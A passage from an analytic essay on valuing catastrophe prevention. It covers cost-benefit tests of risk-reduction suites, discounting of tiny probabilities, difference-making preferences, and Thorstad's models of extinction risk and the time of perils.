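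Published estimates range from about 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. At that value, and with η at 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. In their milder scenario, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With η at 3, society would give up about 10% of its consumption to end that threat. About two fifths of this willingness to pay comes from the background risk of severe economic contractions. If pandemics strike twice as often and contractions are more damaging, society would give up 18%.

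Background risk still raises the value of prevention here, because most people survive. The rule that benefits add no longer holds exactly, so a planner has to calculate welfare for each combination. Society would still pay less to remove both threats than the sum of what it would pay to remove each alone.

The value of a statistical life also becomes less reliable when many people die at once. At the value Martin and Pindyck use, the population of the United States is worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. People pay for small reductions in risk out of their income, but a whole society can't pay several times what it has. Martin and Pindyck find that society would still pay 4% to 9% of its consumption to end pandemics even if a life is worth only 2 or 3 times lifetime consumption.

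### Programmes that look weak singly and strong together

Separate assessment can also lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting programmes that would be worthwhile as a set. The simplest case is when one measure protects against several catastrophes and each assessor counts only one of them. Martin and Pindyck's solution is to treat all the catastrophes that a policy averts as a single type, counting its cost once.

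They don't do this for their seven catastrophes, although the costs overlap. Their costs for averting a mega-virus and for averting bioterrorism both include capacity to produce vaccines quickly. With η at 4, they reject the bioterrorism programme at a cost of 3% of consumption. By their rule, it would be worth funding if sharing the vaccine capacity brought the extra cost below about 1.9%. The costs of averting floods and storms also overlap, because moving and strengthening buildings helps against both.

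Catastrophes can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a war between great powers that would bring both a nuclear winter and the release of an engineered virus, and that either would kill everyone. A food programme would save people only from the nuclear winter, and a stockpile of protective equipment would save them only from the virus, so neither would reduce extinction risk on its own. Together they would reduce it by a full percentage point. An assessor who treated the nuclear winter and the virus as independent 1% risks would credit each programme with almost a full point. Diplomacy that prevented the war would achieve as much as both programmes together. Real catastrophes would not coincide so neatly, but the more likely they are to occur together, the less it helps to guard against only one.

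*What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (Baum, 2015) describes an attempt to take such connections into account. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, planned an "integrated assessment" of all global catastrophic risks together. Researchers would first estimate each risk's probability, timing and severity, and how it interacts with the others. They would then estimate how much each possible action reduces the total risk, what it costs and what moral or legal problems it raises. Finally, they would compare these actions with existing work to see where more support would add most and which actions reinforce one another.

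Baum offers a plan but no rankings. When he wrote, the institute's best example was its work on nuclear war, which could not be used to compare that risk with others. He already expected the best action to vary between people because their abilities and opportunities differ.

A complete integrated assessment of seven programmes would have to cover 128 possible sets, and researchers would have to guess many of the interactions between programmes. A hundred such guesses could easily add more error than they remove. It seems more practical to value each programme separately first, then look for the few connections large enough to change a decision, such as a common cause or a shared vaccine factory.

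In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the study of existential risk for its "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment". They think these models have taken the field away from best practice in climate science and disaster research. Disaster researchers usually ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as what might strike them. A fragile food supply, for example, leaves people vulnerable to several threats. Assessing each threat separately splits the benefit of fixing the food supply among them, and no single share may seem large enough to justify the cost.

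Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that a recommended response will itself do harm. Research on dangerous pathogens, for example, might help people prepare for a pandemic but could also cause one, and an assessment of only the intended benefit would miss that risk. Better joint estimates would not satisfy them, because they also object to the field's reliance on expected value and to the influence of a small, unrepresentative group over its judgements. They want researchers to use more varied methods and give the public a say. A reader can accept their point about lists of threats without accepting the rest.

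### Testing a whole suite at once

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies an ordinary cost-benefit test to a whole suite of measures for the US government, including vaccine development, better laboratory safety, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. It counts only American deaths, so the argument doesn't depend on the value of the long-term future.

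Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war give a 17% chance of one within a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley assume the suite would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

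With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The suite would therefore lower each person's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

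These are cautious values for a life and for discounting. The benefit is over 20 times the cost with the Department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

Martin and Pindyck's extra hurdle hardly affects this suite, because its costs and benefits are both small compared with the whole economy. It would cost about $40 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of American consumption. The weak point is the estimate of how much the suite would reduce risk. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the suite would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That restates the estimate but adds no evidence for it. At their most cautious values, the suite needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points,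 or about a thirtieth of the decade's risk, to justify $400 billion. This seems achievable, but nobody has measured how much the suite would reduce the risk.

### What the bundle hides

Several measures against pandemics would partly do the same job, so adding up their separate benefits would count some of the same lives twice. A single estimate for the whole suite avoids this, but it doesn't show which measures are worth their cost. Shulman and Thornley give rough costs for the parts, which add up to about $320 billion before they round up. The last column below shows how much each part would have to lower the risk of global catastrophe to be worth its cost at their most cautious values.

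| Part of the suite | Ten-year cost | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion | 0.027 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, to detect new pathogens in water | $122.4 billion | 0.019 |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 |
| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 |
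| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 |

Work on pandemics takes about 94% of the money. If AI safety and governance achieved the entire 0.1-point reduction and everything else achieved nothing, the suite would still pass, although 97% of the spending would be wasted. In a less extreme case, suppose the observatory contributed 0.01 points. Its benefits would be about $65 billion and its cost $122 billion, so the government would do better to leave it out, even though the suite as a whole would still pass.

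Shulman and Thornley do defend the pandemic measures separately. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens about once a century, lowering the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument relies on the observed frequency of pandemics, not on a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. But it treats the pandemic measures as one group, and the observatory accounts for about two fifths of that group's cost. Shulman and Thornley do not test the nuclear measures separately, and they note that experts disagree about what those measures would achieve.

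An assessor can look for weak measures in a suite by comparing the benefit that would be lost by dropping each one with the money saved. This works well when measures overlap, but it can mislead when they depend on each other. Suppose two measures cost $6 billion each and produce $10 billion of benefits in total, but only if both are in place. Dropping either one would lose $10 billion to save $6 billion, so each passes the test. Dropping both would lose the same $10 billion but save $12 billion. The assessor therefore also has to try removing measures in groups.

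## Does a contribution count if it will almost certainly make no difference alone?

Someone who gives $10,000 towards Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion suite pays for one part in 40 million of it, so her proportional share of the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is 1 in 40 billion. A whole career in the field might achieve more but would still be very unlikely to determine whether a catastrophe happens. People ignore far larger chances than these in everyday life. A donor could reasonably treat her chance of making a difference as zero and buy malaria nets instead.

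### Ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting is the view that we should ignore very small probabilities when making decisions. It appeals mainly because it handles cases such as Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return for a little money. He is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, paying him has positive expected value. Most people think it would be absurd to pay, and they can justify refusing if they may ignore the tiny chance that he is honest.

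Kosonen (2022) concludes in her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that the view that we should ignore very small probabilities does not undermine the case for reducing existential risk. The view's defenders disagree about how small a probability has to be before it can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignored. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks the threshold is partly a personal matter and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.

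In the simplest form of the view, naive discounting, we ignore every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. The result then depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century is far above all these thresholds. But if that risk is spread evenly over the century's days, the chance of catastrophe on any given day is about 1 in 219,000, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Someone who listed each day as a separate outcome would ignore all 36,500 of them and conclude that humanity was safe. Kosonen finds no privileged level of detail that would prevent this. Grouping outcomes by their value doesn't help, because extinction on one day differs slightly in value from extinction on the next.

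Tail discounting avoids the problem. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at each end, up to the threshold probability. Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't change what we ignore. Extinction stays in the calculation even if it is very unlikely, provided there is a non-negligible chance of something worse and of something better. Kosonen thinks there is, since the future might contain more suffering than happiness or might be very good. But vast suffering lies at the bottom of the ranking, so anyone who thinks its probability is below the threshold would ignore it.

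Tail discounting has its own problems. In some sequences of choices, people who follow it pay for something they could have kept for free. Neither form of the view gives a sensible reason to ignore existential risk as a whole.

### What $10,000 achieves

Another argument against longtermism is that the future is too small to matter once we ignore unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen tests this with a $10,000 donation, which would save about 2.5 lives if spent on malaria nets, at a little over $4,000 per life. She then calculates how large the expected number of future lives must be for the same donation to do as much good by reducing extinction risk. Her figures for AI risk cover any catastrophe at least as bad as extinction.

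| | AI safety | Pandemic prevention | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over the next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 15 billion |
| Cost of the whole programme | $1 billion | $250 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Share of the risk it removes | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Reduction from the whole programme | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 300 billion |
| Reduction from $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 33,000 trillion |
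| Future lives needed to match malaria nets | 25 billion | 125 trillion | 83,000 trillion |

The asteroid figures are so low because astronomers have already found nearly all asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and Kosonen assumes that even a collision with one that large would have only a 1% chance of causing extinction.

Kosonen assumes that 11 billion people live on Earth at any time and that each lives for 80 years. If humanity lasts another 87,000 years, an estimate that considers only natural causes of extinction, there will be about 12 trillion more lives. That is enough for AI safety to do better than malaria nets, but pandemic prevention would need humanity to last about 900,000 years and asteroid detection about 600 million. AI safety would need an expected future of only 265 years, even though she doesn't count lives in the first century. Humanity's expected future is that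 long if the risk of extinction stays at 0.38% a year, or about 31% a century.

The inputs date from 2017 to 2021, and the result for AI depends heavily on the assumption that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Kosonen takes this from Greaves and MacAskill, who thought it plausible, but nobody has measured it. If there are 12 trillion lives to come, AI safety would still match malaria nets even if it were 480 times less effective than she assumes, but there is almost no room for error if humanity can expect only a few more centuries.

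### The argument from making no difference

A donor who accepts these figures can still object that her own $10,000 will almost certainly change nothing. In an interview published as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the arguments she considers. It relies on what she calls state discounting, which differs from ignoring unlikely outcomes because the donor thinks the catastrophe may well happen. The donor considers three possibilities: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it fails to happen whatever she does, or her choice decides the matter. She ignores the third if its probability is below her threshold.

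Whether a donation's chance of making a difference is negligible then depends largely on the threshold. A 1 in 10 billion chance is negligible by Buffon's standard and by Condorcet's, but it is 200,000 times Monton's threshold. Even the donation to pandemic prevention has a chance 40 times his threshold, so of the three donations, he could ignore only the one to asteroid detection.

State discounting can also make a person's preferences circular, so that whichever option she chooses, she prefers another. Kosonen imagines a donor with an implausibly high threshold of 2%, who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. She can save two lives with malaria nets, lower the chance of catastrophe to 3%, or lower it to 4% and also save one life. She prefers the 3% option to the nets because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. She prefers the nets to the 4% option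 because she ignores a difference of one point and the nets save one more life. But she also prefers the 4% option to the 3% option, because she again ignores one point and the 4% option saves a life.

Kosonen's main reply is a case in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, and using any one of them has a small downside and only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid. But if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. An operator who ignores tiny probabilities sees a small downside and no benefit, so she does nothing. If all the operators think this way, the asteroid hits the Earth.

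Kosonen argues from this that the objection fails either way. If people who discount small probabilities ignore what others can do, they let the asteroid hit, which makes discounting implausible. If they consider it, they should also consider what everyone working on existential risk can achieve together, which is not negligible.

The figures in the table make this less decisive than it sounds. A billion dollars spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. The complete pandemic and asteroid programmes would be negligible by both standards. Kosonen says her AI estimate is conservative, and she cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Removing 1% of that risk would be a reduction of 1 in 2,000, well above Buffon's threshold. She concedes there may be some existential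 risks that we could not affect even by acting together.

### When small chances add up

If each of 1,000 defence systems has an independent 0.1% chance of stopping the asteroid, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A million independent systems that each have a one-in-a-million chance would do equally well, although each operator's chance would then be far below Buffon's threshold.

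If an operator knows that the other 999 systems will fire, her own matters only if all of them miss, which happens 37% of the time. Firing it therefore adds about 0.037 percentage points to the chance of a hit, rather than the full 0.1. She should base her decision on this marginal figure, not on the average contribution of 0.063 points.

The 63% figure also assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently. If all 1,000 use the same guidance software, and it has a 0.1% chance of working, they will all hit or all miss, so firing 1,000 is no better than firing one. In a less extreme case, the shared design has a 10% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each system has an independent 1% chance of success, and if it isn't, none can succeed. Each system still has a 0.1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%, and even a million systems could not raise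 it above that. Research projects that share a mistaken theory have the same problem.

Kosonen uses this point to distinguish asteroid defence from Pascal's Mugging. Even if a vast number of people pay the mugger, their combined chance of success is no higher than one person's, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Someone who assesses small contributions collectively can therefore support the asteroid defences and still refuse to pay him.

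Projects that sometimes backfire can each reduce risk alone but increase it together. Imagine a 10% chance of a catastrophe and 1,000 independent projects, each with a 0.1% chance of preventing it if it is coming. If it is not coming, each project has a 0.01% chance of causing one. A single project lowers the total risk from 10% to 9.999%. Multiplying that benefit by 1,000 would suggest that all the projects together lower the risk to 9%, but they actually raise it to 12.2%. They cut the original 10% to 3.7% but add 8.6 percentage points through accidents. Once one project has prevented a catastrophe, further successes add nothing. In the much likelier case that none was coming, every extra project is another chance to cause one.

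### Whose choices should count?

An act consequentialist judges each act by comparing its consequences with those of the other acts open to the same person. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's paper, objects on these grounds to assessing contributions collectively. An operator can choose whether to fire her own system but not whether everyone fires, so it is unclear why the probability attached to everyone firing should affect her decision.

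This seems a good objection to the collective view, but it does not help anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities. The commenter accepts that discounting them may be wrong for another reason. An act consequentialist can refuse to discount, and then the operator's small chance of saving everyone is reason enough to fire.

Someone who wants to keep discounting tiny probabilities and still stop the asteroid might turn to rule consequentialism, which says to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. General acceptance of the rule "fire, even if your chance is tiny" would save the Earth, so a rule consequentialist fires. The commenter replies that nobody chooses which rules everyone else follows, and that obeying an ideal rule when few others do could make things worse. If only three operators are willing to fire, they will almost certainly make the sacrifice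 without stopping the asteroid.

Another answer is to use evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by the outcomes we should expect given that we do it, including what our choice suggests people who think like us will do. Causal decision theorists count only what the act brings about. Suppose there are a million operators, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. If one operator's decision to fire is evidence that raises the chance of everyone firing by one percentage point, it raises the chance of survival by about 0.63 points, which no reasonable threshold would exclude. If the others decide for unrelated reasons, her choice tells her nothing about theirs and the theory doesn't help, as Kosonen acknowledges. The commenter doubts that such correlations are strong enough on Earth to matter. They might be if we also count similar agents across a vast or infinite multiverse,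 but that is a lot to assume to justify a donation.

Kosonen also discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's idea that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference. A vote can help a candidate who goes on to win by a wide margin, because when the voter casts it, the candidate still needs votes and might not get enough. It is unclear whether the idea applies to the asteroid, since a system that misses contributes nothing to the one that hits. The idea fits research better, because many small findings can add up to a solution that no single grant produced.

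All these answers leave open who belongs to the group. If donors use Buffon's threshold, accept Kosonen's figure of 1 in 10 billion for $10,000, and assume constant returns, the group reaches the threshold when a million people give that amount. Each donor should then treat her contribution as worthless if 900,000 people give, but count it in full if 1.1 million do, even though her own gift is the same. Kosonen admits that the right choice can depend on people far away who face similar decisions, perhaps even on other planets. Narrowing the group reduces this oddity, but then people inside and outside it can again ignore chances that together would have reached the threshold.

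### Wanting to make a difference oneself

Other donors don't ignore small probabilities but want to be fairly sure that they personally do some good. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this preference difference-making risk aversion in *On the desire to make a difference*. In one of their examples, a donor has $1,000 and two promising charities to choose from, each with a 50% chance of doing no good. He expects slightly more good from one, but splitting the money might lower his chance of achieving nothing to 25%. The same caution could lead him to prefer malaria nets to work on preventing extinction. Aversion to bad outcomes for the world is different, and could instead be a reason to prevent extinction.

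Greaves and colleagues show that someone with this preference who is trying to do good can choose an option that is worse for the world. The table gives the value of the world after a coin toss, using 1 for an amount that they leave unspecified.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A adds 10 however the coin lands, while option B adds either nothing or 21, so a donor who is averse enough to achieving nothing chooses A. But the world's total value has an even chance of being 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 21 under B. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose B, however cautious they are.

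Several such people with the same goal can also achieve less together than they could have. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe programme and a risky one. The safe programme saves two lives but does a small harm, say equivalent to a tenth of a life. The risky programme saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Each chooses the safe programme because he dislikes the risky one's 50% chance of achieving nothing. Together they do the equivalent of saving 3.8 lives, but if both had chosen the risky programme, they would certainly have saved four.

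Both men agree that the result is worse. Neither has necessarily failed by his own difference-making preference, because if both had taken the risk, one of them would have saved nobody and might have regretted it. Greaves and colleagues add that in other cases everyone can end up with a result they all like less, even by their own difference-making preferences. The same could happen among many funders. If each wants a good chance that its own grants will succeed, they will all avoid long shots, even when a varied set of them would almost certainly produce a success.

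The two donors could avoid the problem by caring about the risk in what they achieve together. But then they would need a reason to count only the two of them, and if they counted everyone, they would be close to caring just about how good the world is.

Greaves and colleagues do not claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. They suggest that many people want their own lives to be meaningful, and that a donation that achieves nothing can feel like a wasted sacrifice. But they find it hard to see why a less helpful choice would provide more meaning if that meaning is supposed to come from helping others.

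*Better difference-making views*, a reply to these criticisms, proposes modified versions of the preference. In one, a donor sorts each option's outcomes by value before comparing them, so it no longer matters which side of the coin produces which result. She would compare the worse result of each option with the 0 from doing nothing, and the better result with the 10. Option A then adds 10 and 10, and option B adds 10 and 11, so she chooses B. Sorting probably wouldn't persuade her to fund work on extinction, though, because a small reduction in extinction risk still improves only a tiny share of the sorted outcomes. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of doing good could still prefer malaria nets.

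### Why maximising expected value avoids the problem

A donor who maximises expected value doesn't need a threshold or a theory about groups. With constant returns, her share of the benefit matches her share of the cost, as it did for Shivani, so she doesn't have to imagine she is deciding for everyone.

When returns are not constant, she considers what others do only as a fact about the world. In the case with a million defence systems, the last one to fire adds about 0.37 in a million to the chance of survival. With 8 billion people on Earth, that is worth about 2,900 lives in expectation, so the operator of that last system should fire it if the cost is less than that. If the systems share a fault or might backfire, she changes the estimate but applies the same rule.

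Greaves and colleagues also prove that people who maximise expected value cannot be trapped as Rio and Renzo are, provided they have the same values and factual beliefs. If one person could do better by departing from the combination of choices with the highest expected value, the new combination would have an even higher expected value, which is impossible. So anyone who expects the others to stick to the best combination has no reason to depart from it. People may still fail to coordinate if they are wrong about what the others will do.

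The drawback of this simplicity is that the donor can't ignore a chance just because it is small. If she places no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, Pascal's mugger can keep raising his offer until paying him has positive expected value. She can object that he has given her no good evidence, but unless she is certain that he is lying, he can respond by promising more.

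## How is the expected value of lowering extinction risk calculated?

A programme that raises the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point adds expected value equal to one hundredth of the value of the future that survival makes possible. That value depends on how long humanity would last afterwards, which depends in turn on extinction risk in later centuries. Today's programmes may not affect that later risk. Estimates of a programme's value can therefore differ greatly even among people who agree on what it achieves now.

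### The same risk in every century

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski built the simplest model, and the philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended it. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v (which no longer stands for an amount of spending), and each carries the same extinction risk, r. This century contributes (1 − r) × v to the expected value of the future, the next contributes (1 − r)² × v, and so on for ever. The total is

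v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v, or four centuries like ours, if r is 20%, and 999v if r is 0.1%. Thorstad uses 20% as his pessimistic figure, which is close to the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference of a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100.

Suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

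f × r × v/r = f × v

In this model, halving the risk r is worth half a century of human life whether r is 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives the programme more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that the programme protects, and the two effects cancel exactly.

High risk weakens the case for this work even more when the cut is measured in percentage points. A one-point cut is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. Someone who argues for this work by saying that humanity is in great danger, both this century and in every later one, is therefore weakening the case.

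Perhaps later centuries will be worth more than ours, because more people will live in them and have better lives. Thorstad models linear growth, in which the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
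|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth raises the value of lowering extinction risk far more for optimists than for pessimists, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity will probably not survive long enough to benefit much from it. At that level of risk, even a programme that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only 0.56v.

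Two points count in the programmes' favour. First, the result assumes that the same money removes the same fraction of a large risk as of a small one. If a risk is large because nobody has taken the cheap precautions, money may remove a bigger fraction of it, and then high risk does strengthen the case. Second, 0.1v is small only compared with the astronomical figures that longtermists often use. With a population of 10 billion and 80-year lives, it equals 1.25 billion lives. At Kosonen's figure of a little over $4,000 per life saved by malaria nets, doing that much good would cost about $5 trillion.

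### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is that extinction risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that some civilisations learn to control their technology and others are destroyed by it.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. The later centuries are worth 9,999v, so surviving this one is worth 10,000v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 200v. The same cut was worth 0.1v when the risk stayed at 20%, so assuming a lower risk in later centuries makes it 2,000 times as valuable.

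Thorstad's formula also covers longer dangerous periods. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when each dangerous century has a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v |

The value falls along each row because humanity has to survive every dangerous century to reach the safe ones. Its chance of surviving twenty dangerous centuries is about 1%.

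If the danger lasts only one century, a high risk this century is again a reason to act. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 200v, while removing a tenth of a 2% risk is worth 20v. The case for reducing extinction risk is therefore strongest for people who think the risk is high this century but extremely low in every later one.

### Why risk has to fall from every source at once

A fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) per century. Reaching 0.01% would therefore require eliminating all man-made risk, unless natural risk also fell.

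The value of solving one risk depends on which others have been solved. Suppose natural extinction risk stays at 0.01% per century, and pandemics, nuclear war and AI each add one percentage point in every century after this one unless somebody solves them for good. With all three unsolved, the centuries after this one are worth about 32v. Solving one raises that to 49v, solving a second raises it to 98v, and solving the third raises it to almost 10,000v. Whatever the order, the last solution adds about 9,900v and the first two together add about 66v.

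The product rule matters when risks recur every century, though it made little difference for risks within a single century when each was below 10%. Even a 1% risk that recurs every century limits humanity's expected future to about a hundred centuries. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics will always carry a 1% risk per century should therefore value work on nuclear war this century at about a hundredth of what it is worth to someone who expects every risk to disappear.

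The high value of surviving this century also depends on the risk staying low. If the risk returned to 20% in one century in every hundred, that value would fall from 10,000v to less than 500v.

### Will risk fall that far?

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the dangerous period to end and finds none convincing. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end it.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and he tries to estimate the most that one kind of wisdom, unity among countries, could contribute. If all countries acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's people would care about twenty times as many people as it does now, so it should treat extinction as twenty times as important. For China and India, each with more than 15% of the world's people, the factor would be less than seven. Both figures are well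 below the required 2,000. But several improvements could multiply one another, and if unity provided a twentyfold gain, everything else would have to provide only a hundredfold gain. Thorstad allows that a combination of virtues might be enough, though he has seen no detailed argument for it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad thinks is probably the best of the three. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend a growing share of them on safety. Under some conditions, this drives extinction risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model risk comes from consumption, whereas the risks that most worry pessimists come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids could steer one towards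 the Earth. And societies do not allocate resources well, because every country would rather let others pay for safety. These objections show that risk is not guaranteed to fall, but they don't show that a fall is unlikely.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those are a tiny part of the total extinction risk. Thorstad doubts that colonies within the Solar System would stop a hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus. Colonies many light years apart might have years of warning, but building them would take millennia, and the table above shows that lowering the risk has little value if the danger lasts that long.

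*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the version of the hypothesis that relies on AI. It lists 18 premises that the case for overwhelming value may need, including that the new technology will be able to deal with every other extinction risk and that there are no unknown risks. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

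Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of premises can make almost any conclusion look improbable, and many of these premises would tend to be true together. Bernard warns that his figures are only illustrative. In the comments he agrees that four broader claims are enough: risk is high now, it will fall a long way, the future will be long and good, and such a future matters greatly morally. Four independent claims that are each 75% likely have a 32% chance of all being true.

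The hypothesis also doesn't have to be likely to raise the expected value a great deal. Bernard quotes a defender who thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a state in which risk is close to zero. If certainty of reaching that state multiplies the value by 2,000, a 50% chance still multiplies it by about 1,000. With a credence of only 10%, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about 20v. Even the 0.56% figure would give more than 1v, ten times the value in the simple model. This seems to me the strongest answer to Thorstad, but it depends on averaging over models that nobody can test, and it won't persuade anyone who ignores small probabilities.

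### Three mistakes in published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets the time of perils aside and recalculates several well-known estimates.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single period with the cumulative risk over a very long time. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. This calculation works only if the reduction raises humanity's chance of lasting the whole billion years by that amount, which is 1 in 100 million. But for humanity to have even that much chance of lasting so long, the risk would have to be below about 2 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower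 than a risk of 20% per century.

A programme today is more likely to lower the risk in this century. If it lowers that risk by a millionth of a percentage point and the risk otherwise stays at 20% per century, it saves about 50 lives in expectation. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, the same reduction saves about 100,000. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives is correct only if later risk is almost zero. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, but he thinks it makes an enormous achievement sound tiny.

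Another mistake is to ignore background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie valued a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the extinction risk from biological threats, assuming that without extinction Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years. They estimated the biological risk in three ways, one of which gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The table shows how that estimate changes when Thorstad adds the risk of extinction from all sources.

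| Total risk per century | Programme lowers biological risk for ever | Programme lowers it this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so they are more cost-effective on most of these assumptions. Many governments would still pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so much of the table falls within what they would spend. The results also depend heavily on the size of the biological risk. Saving a year of life costs at most $1,000 with the highest of the three risk estimates, but can cost up to $3.1 million with the lowest.

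On the "time of perils" view, extinction risk is high now but will fall sharply. If total risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterwards, surviving this century gives humanity an expected million years, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. A programme that works only this century then costs $18 to $50 per year of life, exactly the published figure. Their estimate therefore relies on the unstated assumption that all the other risks will almost disappear.

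The remaining mistake, which longtermists often make, is to assume that about as many people will live as the Earth or the galaxy could support. William MacAskill, for instance, describes a future of 5 × 10¹⁶ people on Earth. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink, because women in most rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

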